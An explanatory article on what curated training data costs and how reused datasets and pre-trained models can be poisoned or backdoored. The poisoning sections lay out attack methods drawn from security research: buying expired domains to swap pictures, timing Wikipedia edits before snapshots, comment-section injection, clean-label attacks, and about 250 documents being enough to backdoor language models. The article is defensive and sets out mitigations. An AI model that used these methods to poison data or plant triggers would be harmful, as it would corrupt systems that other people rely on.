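# The cost of high-quality training data and the security risks of reused datasets and pre-trained models

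## The choice between making, buying and reusing training data and models

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Someone has to find these examples, and for many uses people or filters must also select, check and label them. Such curated data is expensive, so most organisations that want a model download a dataset that a university or company has already assembled, or adapt a model that another developer has already trained. This saves a great deal of money and time, but the organisation also takes on any faults in the data or model, including faults that somebody put there on purpose.

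### How a model gets its behaviour

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. Before training, the weights are arbitrary, so the network's output is arbitrary too.

A model that recognises traffic signs is trained on photographs that people have labelled with the correct answer, such as "stop". For each photograph, the training program compares the model's output with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It goes through the whole dataset many times. The developer keeps some photographs aside as a test set and accepts the model once it gets enough of those right. Nobody writes down the rule that a red octagon means stop, so if the weights contain that rule, it came from the photographs and labels.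 Language models learn from text in much the same way, but most of their training needs no human labels because the correct answer is the next piece of the text.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first and largest round of training uses billions or trillions of examples and runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. This first round produces a pre-trained model, and its developer can save the weights to a file, called a checkpoint, and share it. The recipient can use the model as it is or fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller dataset of their own. In the report's example, a developer fine-tunes a general model on a large collection of radiological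 images.

Suppose a hospital does this with its own scans. It has not seen the data that set the model's original weights. Another company chose that data, and the hospital may have no way to find out what it was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disclosure about training data as limited and inconsistent. The hospital can't find out by reading the weights either. Even BERT, a language model from 2018 that is small by present standards, has about 345 million of them, according to *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a survey by three researchers at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). They concluded that an owner can essentially detect an attack only when the model behaves wrongly, and not by looking inside it. Methods for looking inside models have since become a research field, but they have not made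 weights readable in the way that program code is.

### Four routes and who controls what

An organisation can collect and label its own data, commission or license data from a supplier, download an existing dataset, or start from a pre-trained model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks on training by what the attacker controls: some of the examples, their labels, the model's weights or the training code. The organisation can use nearly the same list to compare what an attacker could control under each option.

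| Route | Who chooses the source | Who sets the labels | Who controls the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and label own data | The organisation, though outsiders may have made the raw material | Its own staff or its own labelling programs | The organisation |
| Commission or license data | The supplier, within the terms of the contract | The supplier's workers or programs | The supplier until delivery, then the buyer |
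| Download an existing dataset | Whoever assembled it | The assembler, or people the assembler hired | The publisher and the hosting site until download |
| Start from a pre-trained model | The model's developer | The developer; the new owner labels only the fine-tuning data | The developer, the hosting site and anyone who modified the weights in between |

Collecting one's own data gives the most control, which Berghoff and colleagues think can make attacks much more difficult. Outsiders can still interfere, because automated labelling and human labellers can both make mistakes or be manipulated. Berghoff and colleagues therefore recommend examining both, and checking random samples of any data labelled by a machine or an outside firm. They also thought the chance of targeted tampering with publicly available data "may be very small", but that judgement is now dated. NIST now says that scraping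 training data from a wide range of public websites makes models more vulnerable, and that an attacker with limited funds could control a fraction of the public datasets in use. A company that builds its own dataset by scraping the web is still exposed to tampering, because other people wrote the content.

A buyer of commissioned or licensed data has a contract with the supplier and can ask how it found the examples and who labelled them. But the buyer receives only the finished dataset, and outsiders can influence the data before it is delivered. In malware detection, for example, attackers can submit their own files to the platforms where security firms pool suspicious software. Antivirus programs then label those files, so attackers can control the content of some examples without altering any labels.

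A downloaded dataset usually comes with neither a contract nor anyone to hold responsible for it. Its user depends on the person who assembled it and on everyone who took the photographs or wrote the text. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so the owners of those sites decide what a user downloads.

Starting from a pre-trained model costs the least but also gives the developer the least control. Developers usually find one on a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people upload and download models and datasets. The model's weights already reflect someone else's decisions about sources, labels and training code, and fine-tuning adds only a comparatively small dataset. BSI's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), a study of attacks on neural networks and defences against them, warns that weaknesses in the base model may persist in models derived from it. The study also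 includes the case where an organisation supplies its own data but pays a service provider to do the training, and so does not control the training process.

Real projects mix these routes. A firm may fine-tune a downloaded model on licensed data and a few thousand examples of its own. It then needs a provenance record of where the model and both datasets came from and who changed them.

### Cheaper, but from whom?

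Berghoff and colleagues write that a developer who needs data can start from scratch or use an existing dataset, which is likely to be more efficient and cheaper but carries additional security risks. Cryptographic checks can show that a file is the one the source sent, but not what happened to the data before that. Even when the developer trusts the source, the researchers argue, nobody can be sure that the dataset is correct or that no one attacked it earlier. An honest university, for example, can unknowingly pass on a collection that someone tampered with before the university received it.

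Their explanation for why developers still reuse data and models is mostly economic. Many developers lack the computing power and expertise to train a large network, so they take one from a large international company or have the whole training done in an environment they do not control. Collecting data from scratch takes money and staff. Data protection law, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, also restricts what developers may gather at home, so they often obtain whole datasets in other countries. They may then find it hard to check how the data was collected. The same concerns apply, in their view, to program-generated synthetic data, which developers use to save money.

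The safest course is "not to rely on data or models furnished by other parties". If that is not feasible, developers should at least document the data and models thoroughly and protect them cryptographically throughout the supply chain.

How far an organisation can follow this advice depends on what it is building. A traffic-sign classifier needs photographs of a limited set of objects, so making everything in-house is laborious but conceivable. Almost no organisation could afford to do the same for a general language model. The advice mainly concerns computer vision in settings such as driving and border control, where a wrong output can kill someone or let the wrong person through, and it fits those settings best.

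Self-created data may not always be the safer choice, either. In a table of example risk levels, the BSI study of 2022 rates well-established datasets as low risk, self-created ones as medium and those of unknown origin as high. This is hard to reconcile with the advice from two years earlier. The study is probably counting poor quality as a risk alongside attacks. It warns that unrepresentative data leaves blind spots. A small dataset made in a hurry is likely to have them, whereas many people have already used and criticised a well-known one. This is a fair argument about quality but a weaker one about sabotage, since wide use does not prove that anyone looked for a hidden attack.

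For models, the table matches the older advice. A model that an organisation trains locally on its own architecture is rated low risk, and a public architecture that it retrains locally is medium. A publicly available model is high risk, partly because an attacker can study its weights to find inputs that fool it, even if nobody has tampered with the model. These ratings are examples without probabilities or costs, so they are not enough to decide whether a given saving is worth the risk.

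### Poisoning, backdoors and a yellow note

Poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model trained on them misbehaves. (NIST calls tampering with the model itself "model poisoning".) The attacker may want the model to perform badly at everything or to misbehave only in certain cases.

Backdoors are the selective kind of attack that matters most for reuse. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a visual pattern or some other circumstance. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it. The attacker adds pictures of such signs to the training data and labels them "speed limit 100". Training can reduce the error on these pictures only by adjusting the weights to associate the note with the false label. The model still recognises ordinary stop signs, because they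 remain in the dataset with their correct labels, and it still recognises real speed-limit signs. But it classifies a stop sign with a yellow note as a speed limit of 100.

The example is a diagram, not a recorded incident, but it shows that the attacker needs doctored pictures in the dataset and, later, a note on a sign. NIST points out that, among the attacks on predictive models in the literature, only backdoor attacks require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. The need to control inputs makes it hard to attack road signs on a large scale, but it hardly hinders an attack on a public website's chatbot, because anyone can type in a word.

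The attack success rate, the usual measure of how well a backdoor works, is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. If a model is shown 200 stop signs with yellow notes and classifies 190 of them as "speed limit 100", the attack success rate is 95%. This rate is separate from the model's ordinary accuracy, and a model with a good backdoor scores high on both.

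### Why an accuracy test does not find it

An accuracy test counts how many items in the test set the model gets right. NIST notes that this usually exposes poisoning that makes a model bad at everything, because the standard scores fall sharply. An attack on one class of objects is harder to detect. Suppose stop signs make up 2% of the test photographs and the attacker has made the model miss half of them. The overall score drops by about one percentage point, which could be mistaken for chance, but a separate score for stop signs would reveal the damage. Berghoff and colleagues therefore recommend choosing test metrics carefully.

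A backdoor escapes the separate score as well. Let *q* be the share of test photographs that contain the trigger, *A* the model's accuracy on clean photographs and *S* the attack success rate. On photographs with the trigger the model can be right at most 1 − *S* of the time, so

measured accuracy ≤ (1 − *q*) × *A* + *q* × (1 − *S*).

When *q* is zero, *S* drops out and the test measures *A* alone. Natural photographs of stop signs with exactly the right note in the right place are so rare that *q* is almost always zero or close to it. If the clean accuracy is 98%, the backdoor works every time, and one photograph in a test set of 10,000 shows the trigger, the score falls by about a hundredth of a percentage point, too little for a tester to notice. BSI likewise notes, in the caption to its drawing of the yellow note, that the model functions normally on images without triggers, which makes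 the manipulation hard to detect in testing.

The problem can be worse if the developer takes the test set from the same downloaded dataset, because some of the doctored pictures may end up in it with their false labels. When the model outputs "speed limit 100" for one of these pictures, the output matches the false label and is scored as correct. A larger test set from the same source does not help. Only test items from another source can avoid this problem, and even those do not reveal the backdoor unless they include the trigger, which the attacker chose and the tester does not know.

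### Flaws that nobody planted

Many problems with reused data are unintentional. Berghoff and colleagues cite work in which up to 30% of the labels in a dataset were wrong by mistake. A dataset may also differ from the conditions in which the model will be used, or come to differ as those conditions change, a problem known as data drift. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists drift as a separate risk from the data supply chain and maliciously modified data.

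A dataset can also cause backdoor-like behaviour by accident. In another of the three researchers' illustrations, the photographs of yield signs in a dataset all carry the same small text tag, apparently left over from their original source. The model learns to recognise the tag instead of the sign. This is called the "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. As with a backdoor, a small pattern unrelated to the sign's meaning decides the answer, and the model can still pass its tests, here because the test photographs carry the tag too.

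Testing on data from another source can expose an accidental flaw, but it won't expose a backdoor unless the data contains the trigger. The model with the tag problem starts to fail on yield signs from another source because the tag is missing. The model with the yellow-note backdoor handles new photographs correctly and fails only on an input that nobody but the attacker has reason to supply. Unlike accidental errors such as mislabelled photographs or stray tags, poison can also be designed to get past a defender's checks, if the attacker finds out what they are.

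## What curated training data costs and what the money buys

An organisation that does not want to depend on strangers' data can pay for its own. It has to collect raw examples or license them from their owners, have workers label them, and have experts review any labels a layperson can't judge. It also has to filter out duplicates and junk, and store the result where outsiders can neither read nor change it. The cost of each step depends mostly on what the data is for. The text for pre-training a language model runs to trillions of words, and developers take most of it from the web for free. A fine-tuning dataset may contain only a few hundred examples, but each can cost a hundred dollars or more.

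### What the text would cost to write

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what developers would have to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. The models came out between 2016 and 2024. The two researchers ignored the quality of the text and counted only words. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute, with no pauses for thought, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That is 1,800 words an hour, so

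cost of the dataset = number of words × $3.85 / 1,800,

or about $2.14 per thousand words. A novel of 70,000 words comes to $150, and a trillion words to about $2.1 billion.

They then compared each result with the cost of training the model, which covers hardware, energy and, for a few models, staff pay. The text would have cost more than the training in every case, usually 10 to 1,000 times as much. The ratio is about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, and the DeepSeek figure is well outside the range in the paper's abstract. A high ratio can result from cheap training as well as a large dataset, and DeepSeek was known for cheap training.

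These figures are replacement costs, which developers do not pay. Kandpal and Raffel stress that most of the writers received nothing. The figures are also not market prices. The formula values the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but the publisher invested $32 million in the 15th edition before printing, about 400 times as much. Kandpal and Raffel conclude that their estimates are extremely low. The wage and typing speed they assume do push the estimates down, but they also assume that a developer would need to replace every word, which pushes the estimates up. Scraped text is full of repetition and boilerplate that nobody would pay to replace. They also cite an experiment in which a model was trained on the same data four times with little loss of quality. A developer who did that could commission a quarter of the words, but the text would still cost more than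 training all 64 models.

Kandpal and Raffel compared the estimated cost of ten recent datasets with the annual revenue of the companies that used them. The cost exceeded a tenth of revenue for eight companies and exceeded total revenue for three of those. This explains why developers of general language models keep using text written by strangers, which such companies can afford to select carefully but not to replace.

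### Licences, a settlement and filtering

Some AI developers pay to license text from publishers such as The Atlantic, Vox Media and Wiley, and from platforms such as Reddit. The parties seldom publish their terms, so the clearest public price comes from a lawsuit. In July 2026 a US federal judge approved a settlement under which Anthropic will pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated books to train its Claude models, according to Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026). The settlement covers about 482,000 works at an estimated $3,100 each, Courthouse News reported, and Anthropic is paying in instalments.

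That is about 20 times what Kandpal and Raffel's formula gives for a novel, but it is compensation for past copying, and a willing seller might have asked for more or less. Anthropic must also destroy the original files it downloaded from pirate libraries, according to the Authors Guild. A developer who takes data of doubtful origin because it is free may later have to pay for it and delete it.

Filtering costs computing time more than wages. Simple rules, such as deleting duplicate pages, are cheap. Many developers also run a small model over the raw text to score each document for quality or danger. A common rule of thumb allows a rough estimate of the cost. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), and merely running a model takes about two. Suppose the main model has *N* weights and trains on *D* tokens, while the filter has *n*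 weights and processes *R* tokens of raw text. Filtering then adds

(2 × *n* × *R*) / (6 × *N* × *D*) = (*n* / 3*N*) × (*R* / *D*)

to the computing bill, as a share of the training run. With a main model of 10 billion weights, a filter of 100 million and one token kept out of every ten, the share is about 3%. A filter ten times larger would bring it to 33%. If the main model has 100 billion weights instead, the small filter adds only about 0.3%, so filtering weighs most on developers of small models. They are also the ones with the strongest reason to download a dataset that somebody else has filtered.

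Text is cheap to store. At about six bytes a word, ten trillion words take up 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard disks. Images and video need far more room. Security is the larger expense, because somebody has to keep and read logs and decide who may open or change the files.

### Labels and expert work

Labelling used to be cheap. Kandpal and Raffel cite pay of $1 to $50 an hour across the field. Models have since become good enough that an ordinary worker often can't tell whether a model's answer is right. Fortune (2024) reported that companies were hiring doctors, lawyers and scientists to label data, and that this was driving up costs.

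Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* tried to compare the cost of labelling data with the cost of computing in 2024. It added up revenue estimates for major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and separately added up the reported computing costs of the final training runs of leading models, including GPT-4o, Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1-405B. The labelling total was about 3.1 times the computing total.

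The two totals do not cover the same things. The revenue came from all of the suppliers' customers, for data that went into many models. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that the computing total covers only a handful of final runs and leaves out the earlier research and the data centres. The omitted costs are large. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI alone spent about $6 billion on computing in 2024, including $1.8 billion on running models for users. The remaining $4 billion or so is nearly five times Scale AI's revenue of $870 million that year. Zhu and Kang also calculate that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, but they attribute most of this to Mercor's growth from a very small base and do not expect it to continue.

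Training SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions in ordinary language into database queries, took $360 of computing. Zhu and Kang estimate that its 600 high-quality annotations cost about $60,000, or 167 times as much. For MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, they assume $100 for each of about 140,000 examples, which comes to $14 million, compared with $500,000 for computing.

The SkyRL-SQL estimate also works out at $100 per annotation, so both cases depend on much the same guess. If that guess were ten times too high, data would still cost about 17 times as much as computing for SkyRL-SQL and about three times as much for MiniMax-M1. But these figures estimate the cost of human labelling, and the developers may have paid less. Zhu and Kang mention that distilling examples from another model is cheaper. The $360 also covered only the last stage of training, after somebody else had spent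 far more on the base model.

At current prices, $100 does not seem excessive for expert work. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or buy training environments. These are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a website, where a model attempts tasks and a grader, usually a program, scores the result. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) gives Chinese prices for recordings of people at work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) and the news site ForkLog report hourly rates.

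| What the buyer pays for | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One training task with its grader | Mostly $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A working copy of a website | About $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One record of a user's actions | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) | Huxiu |
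| One record of a complete piece of work | Up to about 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) | Huxiu |
| An hour of a lawyer's time | $400 | PYMNTS |
| An hour from the best-paid tenth of Labelbox's contractors | More than $120 | ForkLog |

An exclusive environment or task costs four to five times as much as a shared one, according to two founders whom Barber and Denain interviewed. Most buyers presumably accept the shared version, so any flaw in it affects several developers.

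Nobody has reliable totals for spending on curated training data. Investors and insiders quoted in *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry, estimate that AI companies spend more than $10 billion a year on it, nearly all of it from about five companies. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because the five companies would have to average close to $2 billion each, and OpenAI, one of the largest buyers, planned to spend about half that.

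Even the higher figure is small compared with the leading developers' other costs. OpenAI spent roughly $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. The planned $1 billion would be about 5% of that. Barber and Denain likewise expect computing to cost far more than the $1 billion-plus that Anthropic had discussed spending on environments over a year. So Zhu and Kang's title is probably wrong about the largest companies if one counts all their computing. For a small firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model, however, data can account for almost all of the cost.

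### What the money buys for security

An attacker can target a scraped dataset by putting up a web page and waiting for a scraper to collect it. To get an example into a commissioned dataset, the attacker has to be hired to write for it, corrupt one of its writers, or break into the supplier's systems. The buyer can also ask who wrote a suspicious example and withdraw everything else that person wrote. These security gains come more from the contract and the records than from the quality of the work.

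A buyer can also pay to have a second worker confirm every label, which roughly doubles the labelling bill but makes sabotage harder. Suppose a saboteur controls 2% of a supplier's worker accounts, and the supplier sends each of 10,000 examples to one account at random. The saboteur labels about 200 of them. If a second, randomly chosen account must confirm every label, the saboteur controls both accounts for only about four examples. This protection weakens quickly if the saboteur can get more accounts. With 10% of them, the saboteur controls both accounts for about 100 examples.

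More accounts are easy to find. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European workers' accounts on Outlier, CrowdGen, Prolific and similar platforms. Business Insider, in reporting summarised in *AI training is booming*, found at least 100 Facebook groups offering real or fake accounts, about 40 of which Facebook had removed. The trade persists even though the platforms forbid it and try to block it. Most buyers probably just want better-paid work than they can find at home. But the client gets a stranger instead of the known annotator they paid for, and a saboteur could buy an account in the same way.

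Even when the account holder is genuine, a buyer may be paying an expert's rate for text that a model wrote. One researcher asked Barber and Denain about contractors, "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?" Huxiu relays unattributed reports that some experts lend their names to synthetic data.

Curation reduces the number of people who can tamper with the data, but in a small dataset each of them has more influence. If ten contractors each write 60 examples, each supplies a tenth of the dataset, a larger share than any one author of web pages could supply to a large web-scraped dataset. An attacker may need only a small number of poisoned examples, so one dishonest contractor, or one employee of the supplier with permission to edit the files, could be enough.

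The usual quality checks don't test for sabotage either. Huxiu reports that Chinese developers have begun to test purchases by ablation, which means training with and without a batch of data and comparing the results. They blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be messy. Ablation is a sensible way to find useless data, but a poisoned batch could pass it as easily as a backdoored model passes an accuracy test, because the clean examples in the batch would improve the model's score.

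Even careful checking can miss ordinary faults. Many developers compared models using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems screened by human reviewers. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using it after an examination of 138 problems found substantial faults in 59.4% of them. If reviewers miss that many accidental faults, they are unlikely to catch every fault that someone has deliberately hidden.

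Buying good data does not remove the need to trust somebody else's model. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) recommends that companies start from "a capable open model" and continue its training with expert data. Foody is the chief executive of Mercor, which sells such data.

### When the supplier has the weak security

In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had left confidential material from projects for Meta, Google and xAI in publicly accessible Google Docs. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, adds that outsiders could edit some of the files. Edit access poses a greater poisoning risk than a leak because, if an editable file contains instructions for labellers, an outsider could alter thousands of labels by changing one sentence that honest workers then follow. There is no report that anyone did this.

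A larger breach followed at Mercor, whose clients include OpenAI and Anthropic. The company confirmed it to Fortune in the spring of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attackers had first compromised LiteLLM, an open-source AI tool that Mercor and thousands of other firms used. Mercor's customers could hardly have discovered this weakness in Mercor's software by inspecting the data they bought. The hacking group Lapsus$ said it had taken hundreds of gigabytes, according to The Record; Huxiu later put the loss at four terabytes.

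The stolen material included customer data and information about AI training, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to the summary in OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) records at least seven class actions that followed over contractors' exposed personal data, including biometrics and screenshots of their computers. Suppliers collect some of this information to check who is doing the work, so these checks also create a store of personal data worth stealing.

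The accounts of the Mercor breach describe theft, which does not by itself poison a dataset. Halborn, which sells security services, argues that knowing how OpenAI collects its data could help attackers poison it more effectively. This is plausible, because an attacker who knows what a buyer rejects can write examples that get through, but Halborn gives no example of it happening. A more direct worry is that an intruder who can copy files may also be able to change them. A cryptographic check on delivery would not detect changes made before the supplier sent the files.

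The breach seems to have done little lasting harm to Mercor's sales. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% from a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from developers of foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of a report by The Information. Meta had still not resumed work with the company in July. In November, Mercor announced $750 million in new funding at a $20 billion valuation, double that of a year before. About two-thirds of its revenue goes to contractors, and the rest covers recruitment, quality control, security and profit. A buyer cannot tell from the price how much the supplier spends on security, and would have to ask for evidence of it in the contract.

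## How reused datasets are poisoned and how little poison is needed

An attacker can poison a dataset made from public websites without breaking into the supplier's systems. Hundreds of papers had already studied the effects of poisoned data when Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker would get it into a dataset. Their paper, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, describes two cheap methods that require no inside knowledge. Later experiments showed that a language model can learn a simple backdoor from about 250 poisoned documents, even when it also trains on billions of words of clean text.

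### Buying the addresses in a dataset

Publishers often release a large image dataset as a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the pictures themselves. LAION-5B has five billion entries, and its pictures would fill several hundred terabytes. Storage costs, privacy and copyright give publishers reasons not to hand out copies.

The pictures at the listed web addresses can change after publication, even though the list stays the same. Every web address contains a domain name, which its owner rents and has to renew. If the owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and put a different picture at the old address. From then on, everyone who downloads the dataset gets the new picture with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the later user see different data.

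An attacker can gain control of pictures in a dataset by buying the expired domains that hosted them, starting with those that offer the most pictures per dollar. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 41,000 or 75,000 pictures respectively. Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000.

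Someone who buys a domain controls its pictures but not their captions in the dataset. To test whether this is enough for an attack, the researchers picked captions in LAION-400M whose pictures were on domains an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 of these pictures in their own copy of the dataset and trained an image-recognition model on that copy. The model gave a chosen picture the false label they wanted in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a particular picture as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time. An attacker can get control of 40 times as many pictures for $60, although pictures on the cheapest domains may not have the captions the attack needs.

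The researchers also bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. In CC3M, an older list of 3.3 million pictures, one domain looked suspicious, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. The search in LAION-400M was less conclusive, because more than four million of its domains hosted at least one changed picture and the researchers could inspect only a few thousand.

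### Checksums and lost pictures

A publisher can stop split-view poisoning by adding a cryptographic checksum to each entry, a short code calculated from the picture's file. Any change to the file produces a different code. The user's download program recalculates the code and discards every picture whose code does not match. The protection is complete as long as the publisher calculated the codes before the attack.

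Requiring checksums to match is also wasteful, because websites resize and re-encode their pictures for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of CC3M from 2018 and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same checksum. Requiring a match would have discarded 1.8 million pictures, or 62% of those available, nearly all of them probably harmless. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would save more. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches, so the researchers do not consider this a real defence.

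They warned the maintainers of all the datasets they had studied, and the maintainers of six have since added checksums. They also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that sent about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. The table gives their figures for eight datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures | Minimum share that $1,000 could buy | Checksums of the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
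| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 0.32% | Yes, from version 1.2 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 0.61% | Yes |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 0.08% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 0.10% | Perceptual hashes only |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 million | 0.02% | None |
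| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 million | 0.01% | None |

Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC came out after the first version of the paper, so not everyone heeded its warning. Checksums are also useless if nobody compares them, and nearly all the download programs people had written for PubFig and FaceScrub ignored the checksums provided. People are unlikely to spot a bad picture by eye, since *img2dataset* can process 100 million addresses in 20 hours on one machine, according to its PyPI page.

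Some datasets are still distributed as lists of links. When LAION removed links to suspected child sexual abuse material from LAION-5B, the revised dataset it released was again a list pairing text with links (LAION, 2024). Two organisations that download such a list a year apart will have different data under the same name. After an attack, they would need to know exactly which files they had trained on, but most organisations can't identify them, according to *Datasig* (2025), an article by the security firm Trail of Bits.

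### Editing a page at the right moment

Attackers can poison training data taken from Wikipedia, although its editors often revert vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on the live site, and developers train on complete copies, called snapshots, that it publishes twice a month. If a malicious edit is online when the copying program reaches the page, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor reverts it a minute later.

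The attacker therefore needs to know when the program will reach a particular page. Carlini and colleagues found this easy to predict in 2022 because the program went through the articles in numerical order at a steady pace, and Wikipedia published the starting time. Using earlier snapshots, they could predict the moment for most articles to within about half an hour. Allowing for other uncertainty, an attacker could make an edit within an hour of the copy on average, and about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. They calculated that malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles could have ended up in the snapshot. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were easier to poison than English.

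The researchers worked this out from Wikipedia's public edit history, without editing any articles. Wikipedia would limit or ban an account long before it had vandalised hundreds of thousands of articles, so the 6.5% does not predict what a real attack would achieve. But an attacker who needs only a few hundred pages is less likely to hit those limits. Wikipedia could make the timing harder to predict by copying articles in random order. It could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. The researchers estimate that editors catch about 90% of vandalism within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. They reported the problem to Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, and researchers there acknowledged it.

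Comment sections give an attacker access to many more sites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment would end up in a language model's training text. They took a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in several open datasets, and found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages. The program that extracts plain text kept the comment in 71.9% of these cases. Filters for format, language and quality then let 5.5% of the remaining pages through. The chance for a page picked at random is

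0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comment sections. An automated program could try 6,300 pages. The true number could be much higher, because Graf and colleagues did not post anything on real sites, some of which have defences against automated comments that don't show on the page. Their test comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, far shorter than the poisoned documents in the experiments that produced the figure of 250. They ruled out advertisements as a way to insert poisoned text, because the crawlers don't save the text of advertisements.

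### Poison with correct labels

In the yellow-note example, the attacker labelled pictures of stop signs "speed limit 100", and anybody who compared the pictures with the labels would have noticed. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker instead puts yellow notes on pictures of real speed-limit signs and leaves their correct labels alone. Paying a second worker to check every label does not help, because the labels are correct.

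The attack can fail because the model can recognise the sign by its number and shape and ignore the note. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes how Turner and colleagues got around this in 2019 by weakening the natural features of the doctored pictures. If the number and outline of the sign are hard to make out, the note becomes the most reliable clue to the label, and training strengthens the connection between the two. The trained model is then more likely to label a stop sign with a yellow note as "speed limit 100".

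Scraped datasets are full of poor pictures, and a reviewer whose job is to check labels has no reason to object to blurred speed-limit signs with notes on them, though a careful one might wonder why there are so many. The method also suits attackers who can't set labels, such as malware authors, whose files are labeled by antivirus programs.

### About 250 documents

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safe, because even 0.1% of a large dataset is an enormous amount of text. *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, a statement from the British government's AI Security Institute, which worked on the new experiments, says the results contradict the assumption behind this measure.

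In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for making good use of computing power, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and on double that amount. The eight combinations of model and dataset size used between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained each version three times.

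Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every successfully poisoned model, and without the trigger these models produced normal text. The 13-billion-weight model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet the attack needed no more poisoned documents. These documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight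 model's training data. Poisoning 0.1% of that data, the share earlier work assumed an attacker needed, would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

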